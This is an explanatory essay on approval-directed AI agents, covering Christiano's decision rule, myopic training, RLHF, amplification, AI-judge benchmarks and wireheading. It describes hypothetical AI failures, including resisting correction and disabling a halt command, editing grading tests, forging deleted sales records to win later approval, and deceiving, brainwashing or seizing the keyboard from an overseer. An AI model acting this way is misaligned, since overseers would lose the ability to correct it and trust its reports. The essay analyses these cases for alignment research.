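# Approval-directed agents: AI systems that choose the actions their overseer would rate highest

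## The proposal and the background it needs

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that predicts how highly an overseer would rate each possible action, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. The overseer may be one person, a group, or a person working with AI assistants. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals.

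Christiano explained the idea with two characters. His post, which survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website for technical explanations), has a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered that action at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols:

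a = argmax E[A(s,a)]

Here s is the situation Arthur is in and a is an action open to it. A(s,a) is the approval score, or how highly Hugh rates taking action a in situation s. In Christiano's simplest version, this is a number from 0 to 1 that Hugh would settle on after a few hours' thought. E is the expected value, the average of the scores Arthur thinks Hugh might give, weighted by how likely each one is. "Argmax" picks the action with the largest average. If Arthur can predict Hugh perfectly, no averaging is needed and the rule simplifies to a = argmax A(s,a).

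Suppose an odd-looking invoice arrives. Arthur thinks Hugh is equally likely to score paying it at 0.9 (if the invoice is real) or 0.1 (if it is a scam), which averages to 0.5. Arthur is fairly sure that Hugh would score checking with him first at 0.8 and deleting the invoice at close to zero, so Arthur checks with Hugh. These ratings are hypothetical. Arthur can predict them without Hugh rating anything, so one Hugh could oversee a great many Arthurs.

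### Goals, and why a slightly wrong one is a problem

A goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to lead to the best outcome by some standard. If U is a function that scores outcomes, the agent's rule is a = argmax E[U(outcome)], where the outcome depends on s and a. The approval-directed rule also maximizes a score, but its function A scores the action itself, so consequences affect the choice only through Hugh's judgment, or Arthur's model of it.

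Researchers worried about goals because goals are hard to write down and capable systems pursue them literally. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of a boat-racing agent that went round in circles crashing into obstacles instead of winning the race, because its designers had got its reward subtly wrong. The worry about more capable systems rests on two further arguments, which the review also covers. The first, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a system will not drop a bad goal just because it gets smarter. The second is that staying switched on, keeping the current goal and acquiring resources are useful steps toward nearly any goal. An agent with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist people who try to correct it.

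Christiano called this kind of trap "lock-in." A goal-directed AI with the wrong goals might never fix the mistake on its own, and he thought the same could happen with a bad theory of decision-making or bad starting beliefs. An approval-directed agent commits to much less in advance. In a situation nobody foresaw, it does what Hugh would rate highest, and a change to its own design is one more action for Hugh to rate. Christiano also expected milder failures. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated everything carelessly, he would get a lackadaisical assistant rather than one working hard against him, and he would probably notice. Nobody had built such an agent, and Christiano hedged these arguments a good deal.

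### Rewards, returns and human ratings

Later attempts to build approval-directed agents mostly used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

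*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is mostly random and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts, the policy settles on a sensible rule, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

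What the agent learns to maximize is usually not the next reward but the return, the sum of rewards over all later steps:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The thermostat example also shows what changes when approval replaces an ordinary reward. In a room at 60°F, turning the heater on earns nothing at once, because 61°F is still too cold. The reward comes several steps later, so an agent trained on it with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer "on" to "off." If the agent is trained on Hugh's approval score instead, it learns to turn the heater on even with γ = 0, because Hugh foresees that the heater will warm the room and scores "on" highly straight away. Training in which only the immediate score reinforces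 an action is called myopic training, and it is the usual way to turn Christiano's decision rule into a working algorithm.

Companies already train AI systems on human ratings on a large scale, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic recipe Lambert describes, engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of several responses is better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score new responses. Finally, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, optimizing for its scores too hard makes the language model worse, so a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the starting model.

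Standard RLHF has one step, with the whole response counted as a single action. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Because there is no later reward for the response to influence, this is already fairly close to approval-direction, and the reward model corresponds to Arthur's estimate of Hugh's rating. The match is loose, because a labeler's comparison of two answers is far from a verdict Hugh reached after hours of thought. Engineers can also train a model over many turns, in which case a response may score well because of what it leads to.

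Human feedback alone does not make a system approval-directed. In the 2017 work that introduced modern RLHF, with Christiano as first author, people compared short clips of agents playing Atari games. A predictor turned the comparisons into rewards, and the agent maximized those rewards over time. Such an agent will accept a poorly rated action now to get well-rated ones later, whereas Arthur, following the 2014 rule, would take whichever action his overseer would rate highest now.

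### The act-based family

Christiano came to see approval-direction as one of several designs with the same appeal. In a later post on Arbital, he grouped it with imitation learning and narrow preference learning under the name "act-based agents," which he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky. An imitation learner does what the user would do, or would tell it to do. A narrow preference learner works out what the user wants done next and does that.

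In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano contrasted two readings of "learn what I want." On the ambitious reading, the AI learns a person's preferences about the very long run well enough to keep pursuing them after the person has died. On the narrow reading, it learns, for example, that the person is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a particular bug without introducing new ones. The narrow learner may correct mistakes the person would recognize as mistakes, but it does not replace the person's short-term aims with wildly different ones on the grounds that these better serve the person's deeper values.

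The three related approaches would handle the bug differently. An imitator writes the fix that the user would have written, even if it is clumsy. A narrow preference learner infers that the user wants the crash gone and everything else left alone, and looks for a fix that does this. An approval-directed agent writes the fix that the user would rate highest on careful inspection, which the user might never have thought of. In ordinary cases all three probably produce similar code. Christiano argued for treating them together because even a crude model of a person is enough to tell that killing the user is not something the user would do, approve of or want done next.

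The boundary between act-based and goal-directed agents is hard to draw exactly. Christiano illustrates this with a machine choosing a chess move. A person watching might think that castling looks best. They might also want to keep the bishop, which is already a preference about consequences, and to win the game. They may want to win so that people respect the research team, and want that respect as part of a fulfilling life. All of these preferences bear on the same move. The person could also have preferences about something smaller than the move, such as single steps in the calculation that produces it.

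Approval-direction sits near the "castling looks best" end of the scale. Christiano admitted that he did not know what the important change along this scale was, where errors stay harmless, or where learning is feasible, which leaves a real gap in the definition. A person who says that castling looks best presumably thinks it helps to win, so people dispute whether an approval score is just an indirect way of specifying a goal.

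### What "tool-like" means

Approval-direction is attractive partly because it might give people a very capable system that still behaves like a tool. The hope for such a system is older than the design. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's argument that AI development could reach superhuman ability through a growing collection of specialized tools, with no component that plans toward a goal. They also report that Bostrom and the writer Gwern worry people would be too tempted to give such tools more general abilities. They add that a system of tools might behave as an agent even if none of its parts does.

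"Tool" is too loose a word to test anything against, so it needs a working definition. A system is tool-like, as the term is used from here on, if it shows three signs:

- It does the task set, and does not add projects of its own.
- It stops when told.
- It does not try to influence what people will ask of it next, or how they will judge it.

An outsider can check all three signs from the system's conduct, without settling what goes on inside it. A coding assistant asked to fix one bug fails on the first sign if it also rewrites the company's login system because it judges a different design to be better. It fails on the second if it disables the command that would halt it, and on the third if it edits the tests that grade its work or slants its report to get a longer assignment.

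The decision rule alone does not guarantee this tool-like conduct, which depends on how the overseer rates actions. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considered an agent that has strict instructions to turn off but believes it could serve its users better by staying on. A goal-directed agent with that belief has a reason to stay on. An approval-directed agent turns off unless the overseer would make an exception and rate staying on higher. Christiano regarded this as the right behavior, because the overseer would be the one making any exception and would take account of what the agent knows. But if the overseer would rate a persuasive pitch for a bigger project above the plain result, the agent will make the pitch.

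Christiano made a stronger claim about the third sign. He described a version of Arthur that learns from examples and eventually works out that "approval" refers to whatever score Hugh later enters. He wrote that even this Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgments, because it only picks the action with the highest predicted score. He also noted that what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now, which complicates the claim.

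### From a blog post to training algorithms

The 2014 post said little about how to train such a system. Christiano's follow-ups in 2015 and 2016 moved toward a design that people could build. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* he described a pair of learning programs. The first proposes an action, and about 99 times in 100 the system carries it out. In the remaining cases the second program may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator investigates with the help of further approval-directed agents and gives the proposal a score of plus or minus one. The challenger also gets a score for whether the challenge was appropriate. Each program learns only from the score for that single decision. The proposer in effect chooses as though its action will be reviewed, so reviewing a small share of actions should influence all of them. Christiano stressed that someone could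 write this code at the time, but he expected it to fall short of the best existing systems in most domains.

In *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano (2018) republished the original post as groundwork for a larger plan in which people and AI assistants together oversee each new, slightly stronger system. He had claimed in 2014 that it would be difficult to get an approval-directed agent from a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and selects them by their behavior. By 2018 he thought that such a search, including the gradient-based training behind modern neural networks, could probably produce one.

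Researchers then turned the idea into algorithms. In 2020, a DeepMind group published decoupled approval, in which the overseer evaluates a different action from the one the agent takes, so the agent has less to gain by corrupting the feedback. MONA, published in 2025, trains agents on long tasks using approval at each step instead of later rewards.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, discusses the concept in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He dismisses the amplification algorithms (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification) as too weak to matter, but wants to keep the intuition behind them. His example is human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend will often not want to trick that friend into thinking well of them, because they imagine the friend being appalled by the plan even as they consider it. Byrnes takes this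 as evidence that a powerful mind can work in roughly this way, but says he does not know how to build an AI that does.

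## What the overseer is asked, and how the overseer's ability limits the agent

An approval-directed agent acts on its answer to a hypothetical question, so the wording of that question matters. In the 2014 post on Arbital, Christiano worded it for the easiest case, a machine that can handle questions in ordinary language. The agent, Arthur, imagines that its overseer, Hugh, understands the current situation and has to score a proposed action between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), with a few hours to settle on a number.

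Hugh's few hours are imaginary, so a designer can change the overseer by rewriting the sentence that describes him. "Hugh with a few hours" could become "ten engineers with a week and a laboratory," though Arthur may find the engineers harder to predict. A real Hugh often won't know what Arthur knows, so the clause about Hugh understanding the situation assumes away a hard problem that anyone building such a system has to solve.

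Christiano later described the score as how good the overseer would consider the action "upon reflection." DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a rough analogy. Its neural network quickly suggests promising moves, and a search then plays out many continuations before the program chooses a move. The search often overturns the network's first suggestion. Approval-direction similarly calls for the judgment Hugh would reach about the next action after a lot of thought.

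Christiano worried that very long reflection could change Hugh and lead him to give strange answers. Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. A few hours of reflection would leave less room for such changes, and the result would be easier to predict. Christiano suggested specifying the conditions further, by using what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk in completely normal conditions. He expected people to move to more exotic overseers eventually, but in small steps, with AI assistants helping to check each one.

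### Why rating an action takes less knowledge than rating a future

The goal-directed alternative requires someone to score outcomes, and for a very capable system an outcome could mean the whole future. Christiano thought a person would need extreme reflection to do this well. The future may last billions of years and contain worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. He argued that rating an action is a much more modest task, and gave the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond.

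Suppose Arthur has lifted both boxes and, from a slight difference in weight, is 70% confident that the diamond is in box A. Hugh rates each choice by his own probability that the chosen box holds the diamond. If Hugh has felt the same weights and draws the same conclusion, he rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, and Arthur picks A.

Now suppose Hugh has also X-rayed the boxes. He will give the right box 1 and the wrong box 0. Arthur hasn't seen the X-ray, so its expected score for A is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, which is 0.7 again. Hugh's extra knowledge makes no difference to the choice. This holds generally if Hugh's evidence includes all of Arthur's and they reason from the same starting beliefs:

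E[Hugh's probability for A] = Arthur's probability for A

The expectation is Arthur's, taken over everything Hugh might have found out.

A problem arises when Hugh knows less than Arthur. If Hugh never learns about the weights, he rates both boxes at 0.5 and Arthur's evidence goes unused. Christiano concluded that the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows and think for at least as long, but nothing more. People could then actually carry out the reflection, with AI assistants, and train a system on the results.

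The example is easy because everyone agrees that the diamond is the prize. When an action will have effects for decades, Hugh must also judge which effects are worth having, and there is a limit to how well he can do that in a few hours. The standard of "everything the agent knows" is also hard to meet when the agent knows a great deal.

### How Hugh should use the scale

Christiano's basic advice to Hugh was to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. In simple settings, Hugh can rate the best action 1 and every other action 0. If Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings perfectly, this is enough for Arthur to do exactly what Hugh would have told it to do. The ratings between 0 and 1 matter because Arthur is usually unsure how Hugh will rate an action.

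Christiano gives an example in which correct ratings lead Arthur to take a bad risk. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It also thinks Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected score of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. Taking a detour is best only if the bridge would collapse, so its expected score is 0.01. Arthur drives across, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to save a few minutes. Hugh's ratings are correct whether or not the bridge is sound, but they don't record how bad a collapse would be.

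Christiano gave two fixes. In one, Hugh rates the action by what Arthur knew at the time and scores crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, so crossing on a guess scores badly even when the bridge holds. In the other, Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes, with a very bad score for a fatal crossing and a small penalty for needless caution. Suppose Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, −100 for a fatal one, 0.9 for an unnecessary detour and 1 for a necessary one.

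| How Hugh rates | Expected score for crossing | Expected score for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 otherwise | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 for the best action given what Arthur knew, 0 otherwise | 0 | 1 |
| By the stakes, with −100 for a fatal crossing | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901 |

With the other figures unchanged, any score below −8.9 for a fatal crossing makes Arthur take the detour. The negative numbers are only for convenience, because Hugh can rescale the same ratings to run from 0 to 1 without changing their order or relative spacing. Crossing then scores 0.99, as it did at the start, but the detour scores about 0.999.

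Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both fixes. Rating Arthur on what it knew requires Hugh to find out what Arthur believed about the bridge, and rating by the stakes requires him to put sensible numbers on disasters. Christiano added that both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

He also recommended that in high-stakes situations Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him directly, even when Arthur has correctly predicted Hugh's answer. An agent that asks only when it is unsure will not ask when it is confident but wrong.

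### The ability limit, and Move 37

Even with a perfectly calibrated scale, Hugh's judgment limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Christiano wrote that the limit is the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. Arthur will drop a brilliant plan if Hugh would mistakenly give it a low score. One of Christiano's biggest concerns was whether such an agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, though he was "cautiously optimistic."

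A good test case is AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Move 37 of the second game was one that hardly any professional would have played. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, and AlphaGo itself estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as excellent.

If the same program had been an approval-directed agent whose overseer was a strong professional with a few minutes to think, the overseer would probably have rated Move 37 below several ordinary moves, and the program would have played one of those. A few hours with a board might have changed the overseer's mind.

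Christiano's 2014 post offers several ways to raise the limit that Hugh's ability places on the agent. The imagined Hugh can have more time, powerful computers, many assistants or the benefit of hindsight. He can also judge smaller decisions. In a chess program, Christiano suggested, Hugh might rate choices about which lines of play to explore next rather than the final move. Similarly, a professional Go player could endorse each step of AlphaGo's search as worth exploring without foreseeing its result, and the program might still play Move 37. Christiano accepted that a system made of approval-directed parts could make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he considered this an advantage.

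The advantage has a drawback, because Hugh is then vouching for the method instead of the move. In Go he can check the method by counting wins. For a business strategy or a research program, he may have to wait years for results, and by then a flaw in the method could have shaped thousands of decisions. A similar problem arises if Hugh approves of moves simply because the Go program's strange moves have worked before. That is a reasonable basis for approval, but it brings back some of the risks of rewarding whatever gets results.

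### Building a stronger overseer

Christiano's main remedy, usually called amplification, was to make the overseer more capable as the agent improves. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes the amplified overseer as Amp(M), a human who answers questions with access to a model M. In imitative amplification, M learns to copy the answers Amp(M) would give. In approval-based amplification, M learns to produce answers that Amp(M) approves of, so it is closer to the 2014 proposal.

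With Arthur as the model and Hugh as the human, one round of approval-based amplification might go like this:

1. Arthur receives a task, such as fixing a fault in a large program, and proposes a change 3,000 lines long.
2. Hugh can't review 3,000 lines himself, so he breaks the job into smaller questions. What does this function do after the change? Can someone without a password now reach this page?
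3. Copies of Arthur answer these questions. Hugh follows up where an answer looks thin, perhaps by asking another copy to check it.
4. Hugh combines the answers into a single approval score for the proposal.
5. Myopic training on this score adjusts Arthur to make high-scoring proposals more likely.

In the next round, the helpers are copies of the improved Arthur, so the overseer improves too. As an idealized example of how much this could help, suppose one copy can reliably review 100 lines and Hugh can coordinate 30 copies, which together cover the 3,000 lines. If training then teaches Arthur to handle 3,000 lines alone, the next team of 30 can cover 90,000.

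Real training would lose something at every round, and some jobs are harder to split into separate pieces. Thirty reviewers who each read a different hundred lines could miss a security hole that depends on how two distant files interact. Hubinger raises the same worry about flashes of insight, which a team working on small pieces might never have.

The overseer in this scheme is slow and expensive, but training lets Arthur produce in moments something the whole team would endorse after hours. Arthur can therefore surpass any individual human while staying below its overseer, so the ability limit still holds, but at a higher level. Hubinger notes that the model can stand in for the human in some cases, for instance when it is confident. In a related scheme called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and the judge and one debater together oversee the other debater.

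Approval has an advantage over imitation when people can recognize a good idea that they could not have come up with themselves. If Arthur imitated Hugh's team, Arthur could produce Move 37 only if somebody on the team would have thought of it. With approval, Arthur can propose the move, and the team only has to see that it is good.

According to Hubinger, this makes the approval version harder to trust. If imitative amplification worked perfectly, it would end in an enormous tree of humans consulting other humans. The approval version ends in a tree with models throughout, each maximizing the approval of a human who is consulting an older model. Any of those models might have learned to win approval with bad ideas that sound convincing.

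### Knowing what the agent knows

Amplification is also supposed to deal with the missing evidence in the diamond example. The overseer has to know whatever the agent knows that bears on the action, which researchers call the informed oversight problem. A copy of Arthur is an obvious assistant here because it has learned everything Arthur has. If Arthur chose box A because of its weight, a copy can tell Hugh to weigh the boxes.

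Judging an action is harder when the knowledge behind it can't be put into words. Christiano's example was a program that learns to fly a drone by trial and error. Engineers can train it on how well the drone flies, but it is much harder to build a system that can explain to an operator why a particular motor adjustment was the right response to a gust. The program has learned from thousands of hours of flight, and an operator who looks at one adjustment has none of that experience.

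In many cases Hugh can skip the explanation and watch the drone fly. Christiano thought explanations were needed mainly where a demonstration falls short. His examples were tasks whose success a human may not be able to judge, tasks that may take years, and tasks that may give the system a chance to interfere with the people evaluating it. These are the cases that matter most for very capable systems.

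The copies may also not be candid. They too were trained on approval, and Hubinger points out that this gives a model a direct incentive to fool its human, which could make it more likely to hide facts. But he thinks training on approval might also produce more helpful assistants, and so a better-informed overseer. He does not settle which effect would be larger.

### How much cleverer must the overseer be?

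Christiano's standard for success is that if people can automate a task at some cost, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it for not much more, and in a way its operator is happy with. For example, if someone could build an AI that designed rockets as a step toward making paperclips, an approval-directed agent should be able to design the rockets without the unwanted side effects.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that this standard would be very hard to meet when people train an agent on approval at each step. The overseer has to work out in advance every mechanism that the agent is supposed to learn to use, so Ngo thought the overseer would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a significant margin. He also used AlphaGo as an example. DeepMind could train it with a simple rule that recognized a win. Ngo estimated that AlphaGo would have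 arrived years or decades later if the engineers had first needed to understand the merits of each move.

He made the same point using the example of an email. An overseer who must score the email when the agent sends it has to guess how the recipient will react, while one who rewards outcomes can wait for the reply.

This is a strong argument for games and for emails, where results arrive quickly and anyone can understand them. It is weaker when results take longer to arrive. Nobody can wait a hundred years to find out whether a policy was wise, and Ngo agreed that feedback on plans lasting years or decades has to rely on prediction whichever method people use. He also thought his argument applied less to systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. Rohin Shah, who defended step-by-step approval in reply to him, said that somebody has to make the long-range prediction,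 and that people can't yet trust the agent to do it by their standards. Shah was counting on amplification or debate to produce an overseer smarter than the agent, and he conceded that approval had little or no advantage if the agent would be smarter.

The disagreement is about whether Hugh, working with copies of Arthur, is more capable than Arthur alone. Christiano's diamond argument suggests that a small margin is enough, provided the copies pass on what they know. Ngo considered amplification an important line of research but did not assume it would produce such an overseer.

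Byrnes is more pessimistic about amplification. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he points out that an agent will consider far more plans than any person could inspect, so it needs a learned model of its overseer to evaluate them. That model has the same gaps in knowledge as the overseer. He imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances." He made up the phrase to represent an idea that present-day humans don't understand, so a model of one couldn't judge whether the plan is any good.

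A reader replied that the AI also started without the concept and must have built it from simpler ones. It could therefore explain those in turn, and if it can't, Hugh has a good reason to say no. That seems right for concepts that can be built up in a few steps. It is less reassuring if a human would need ten years of study to follow the explanation, because the imagined Hugh has only a few hours. Amplification would spread the study over many copies, but Byrnes doubts that this can work. He refers readers to his separate argument that a system cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning, as a person does over a career.

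### Evidence on AI judges

The broader research problem is scalable oversight, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) defines as giving an AI a good feedback signal for work that the overseer can neither do nor check. The paper's example is a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which a non-expert can't easily grade. Amplification needs AI assistants that can judge such work well, and researchers have started to measure how well they judge it.

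*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the closest test of Christiano's rating question. It tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research before anyone has carried them out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

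The human results test a modest form of reflection. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other's preferences at an estimated rate of 53%, barely better than chance. After discussion, and counting only judgments made with strong confidence, the rate was 68%. Restricting the set to clear differences in score raised the estimate to 77% for the final benchmark. Some of the early disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some arose because one person had misread the proposal. Reflection seems to have helped, but Baig and colleagues also removed the less confident judgments, so discussion doesn't account for the whole increase. An agent that must predict "what Hugh would say" about a research plan is trying to predict a noisy judgment.

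Baig and colleagues report that frontier models chose the researchers' preferred proposal between about 41% and 60% of the time, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. With only 92 pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points either way, so even the best score is hard to tell apart from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they did well on general tests of agentic work. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how well each proposal fit the question. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

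These numbers are discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a strong overseer out of today's models, but they don't show how well a model could judge under good conditions. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did very little reasoning and had no web search. Neither the humans nor the models got close to the few hours that Hugh has. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody ran the proposed projects to see which ones would have succeeded.

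Arthur's rule picks the highest-rated action, so it depends much more on the order of the ratings than on their average. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI and human scores for scientific proposals and found that AI judges may match people's average scores without consistently separating strong proposals from weak ones. The best AI judge on this measure, a Claude Sonnet model, had a correlation of 0.46 with human scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It also marked proposals too low overall. If it marked every proposal too low by the same amount, that would not affect Arthur's choice, but the poor ordering would harm it.

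*SoundnessBench* (2026) shows how much a model's judgments can depend on the wording of the question. Given a standard prompt, the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B recognized every proposal that experts considered sound, but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, the same model caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals in the same set, but its recognition of sound ones fell to 74.4%. An approval-directed agent that learned from the first set of ratings would have had almost no reason to avoid bad plans.

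AI systems do much better when success doesn't depend on someone's judgment. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic built automated researchers that tried to fix specific failures, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. Each one repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and checked the result against safety benchmarks. The automated researchers' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The team chose this kind of problem partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works, so a flawed human judgment can't let an error through. Hugh has no benchmark to check his ratings against when he rates an action before Arthur takes it.

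## Approving an act now and winning approval later

"Maximize Hugh's approval" can mean two things. Arthur could take the action that Hugh, as he is today, would endorse, which is what Christiano's rule describes. Or Arthur could bring about a future in which Hugh gives high ratings. That future is a goal like any other, and an agent that pursues it has a reason to influence Hugh himself.

Suppose Arthur has accidentally deleted a week of Hugh's sales records. It can report the mistake, or it can forge some plausible records, in which case Hugh will find everything in order tomorrow and praise the quick work. If Hugh understood the forgery today, he would be appalled. His ratings might look like this:

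| | Report the mistake | Forge the records |
|---|---|---|
| How Hugh would rate the plan today, if he understood it | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| What Hugh will actually enter tomorrow | 0.4 | 0.95 |

An agent with the first objective goes by the top row and reports the mistake, while an agent with the second goes by the bottom row and forges the records. The two agents may agree about every fact, including how pleased Hugh will be tomorrow.

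The first agent chooses a = argmax E[A(s,a)], where A is the rating Hugh would give as he is now. The second chooses a = argmax E[r₁ + γr₂ + …], where each r is a number Hugh actually enters after the action, however the action has affected him by then.

The top row applies only if Hugh understands the plan. If he sees only a message that the records are back, he will rate the forgery highly today too, and both agents will forge. When Hugh enters his score matters much less. He can enter it next month, as long as it reflects what the present, informed Hugh thinks of the action. The two agents differ in whether a change that the action causes in Hugh can count in the action's favor.

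### Wireheading and Demski's analogy

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, compared approval-direction with an older fix for a related problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018). The problem is wireheading, in which an agent gets a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score. The name recalls experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. Demski sorted agents into three categories. Byrnes later laid the comparison out as four cases, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*:

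| Case | What the agent does | How it regards a plan to tamper |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Maximizes the number its utility function will output | Rewriting the function to output a huge number looks excellent |
| (b) | Judges plans with the utility function it has now | The current function gives the rewriting plan a low score |
| (c) | Maximizes the evaluation a human will give | Deceiving or brainwashing the human looks excellent |
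| (d) | Judges plans as the human would judge them now | The human, not yet brainwashed, gives the brainwashing plan a low score |

A robot whose utility function counts the clean rooms in a ten-room house can either clean all ten or rewrite the function to return 1,000 and sit still. If it chooses the action that will lead the function to return the highest number, it compares 10 with 1,000 and rewrites the function. If it instead uses its present function to score each predicted future, sitting still scores 0 because no rooms get cleaned. The robot therefore cleans, even though it correctly predicts that the rewritten function would return 1,000.

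Demski calls the problem in case (a) "the easy problem of wireheading" and the agents in case (b) "observation-utility agents." Byrnes traces the approach in case (b) to Daniel Dewey's work from 2011, and Dewey credited Nick Hay with the idea from 2005.

The problem is harder when the utility function refers to a person. If the robot's function measures how happy the owner is with the house, the robot can raise its score without changing the function by showing the owner doctored photographs. Demski's observation-utility agents include designs in which the AI is unsure what a human wants and treats the human's behavior as evidence. Such a design still needs a definition of how much the human likes a plan, and Demski thinks the agent can usually manipulate whatever that definition measures, often to the point of wireheading. He calls this the hard problem of wireheading and presents approval-direction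 as the fix for it.

The analogy is good but inexact, because the judge in case (b) is a program the agent can run, while in case (d) the agent has only a learned model of a human judge. Demski names trust in this model as one of two new problems, the other being how the system can compete with systems that plan ahead. Demski and Byrnes also describe slightly different versions of the fix. Demski has the human approve individual actions, while Byrnes has the current human judge plans. Judging plans lets the agent look further ahead, but it makes the judge's job harder. For example, Hugh will object to "forge the records" on its own but could easily miss it as step 40 of 60.

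Demski's post also gives a reason to doubt that examples alone can teach an agent the right judge. An AI trained to recognize bridge-building from camera images that people have labeled could fool itself by putting a screen in front of the camera and playing a video of a bridge going up. Its designers can punish that trick, but they can't list every trick in advance. A better design would apply the labels to the AI's model of the physical world, so that a video wouldn't count as a bridge.

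When people train a system to recognize "building a bridge" from labeled examples, the hypothesis "a situation that people labeled as building a bridge during training" fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept. More labels cannot separate the two, because nobody can mark the same example both positive and negative. Ratings have the same weakness. "The number somebody entered for this action" fits the past scores from Hugh, the overseer, at least as well as "what Hugh thinks of this action," and the two differ only when something other than Hugh's opinion sets the number.

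Demski suggested asking people to classify invented cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody is labeling anything. Applied to approval, this could mean asking Hugh to rate a described case in which a thief has stolen his password and entered a perfect score. Demski wasn't sure exactly how this would work. He also pointed out that people would need understandable explanations of the AI's learned concepts, which is a large problem in itself.

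### The learner with time stamps

Christiano had faced a version of this in 2014. On Arbital, he described an Arthur that has no grasp of language and learns what "approval" means entirely from examples. He wrote the score as approval[T](a), which is A(s,a) with the situation identified by its time, T. At each step, Arthur predicts the score for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. The clock then advances, and Arthur records what its sensors show. Hugh can enter a score for any action at any past time, including actions Arthur didn't take. Arthur updates its predictions before the next step.

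Christiano expected this Arthur to "make no effort to manipulate these judgments," even after working out that the judgments are just whatever Hugh later enters. He contrasted it with AIXI, which would seize the keyboard if it could. AIXI is an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that takes whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward.

A reader doubted this because Arthur seemed like an AIXI that cares only about the next reward, and such an AIXI would still manipulate Hugh if it could do so in one step. Christiano answered with an example of two actions, X and Y. Action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher than X whether or not he has been manipulated.

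Suppose the unmanipulated Hugh rates X 0.5 and Y 0.6. A one-step AIXI takes X because it would receive 0.7 for X and only 0.6 for Y. Arthur compares the two actions as rated by the same Hugh, so it takes Y whether it expects Hugh to stay as he is (0.6 for Y against 0.5 for X) or to be manipulated (0.8 against 0.7).

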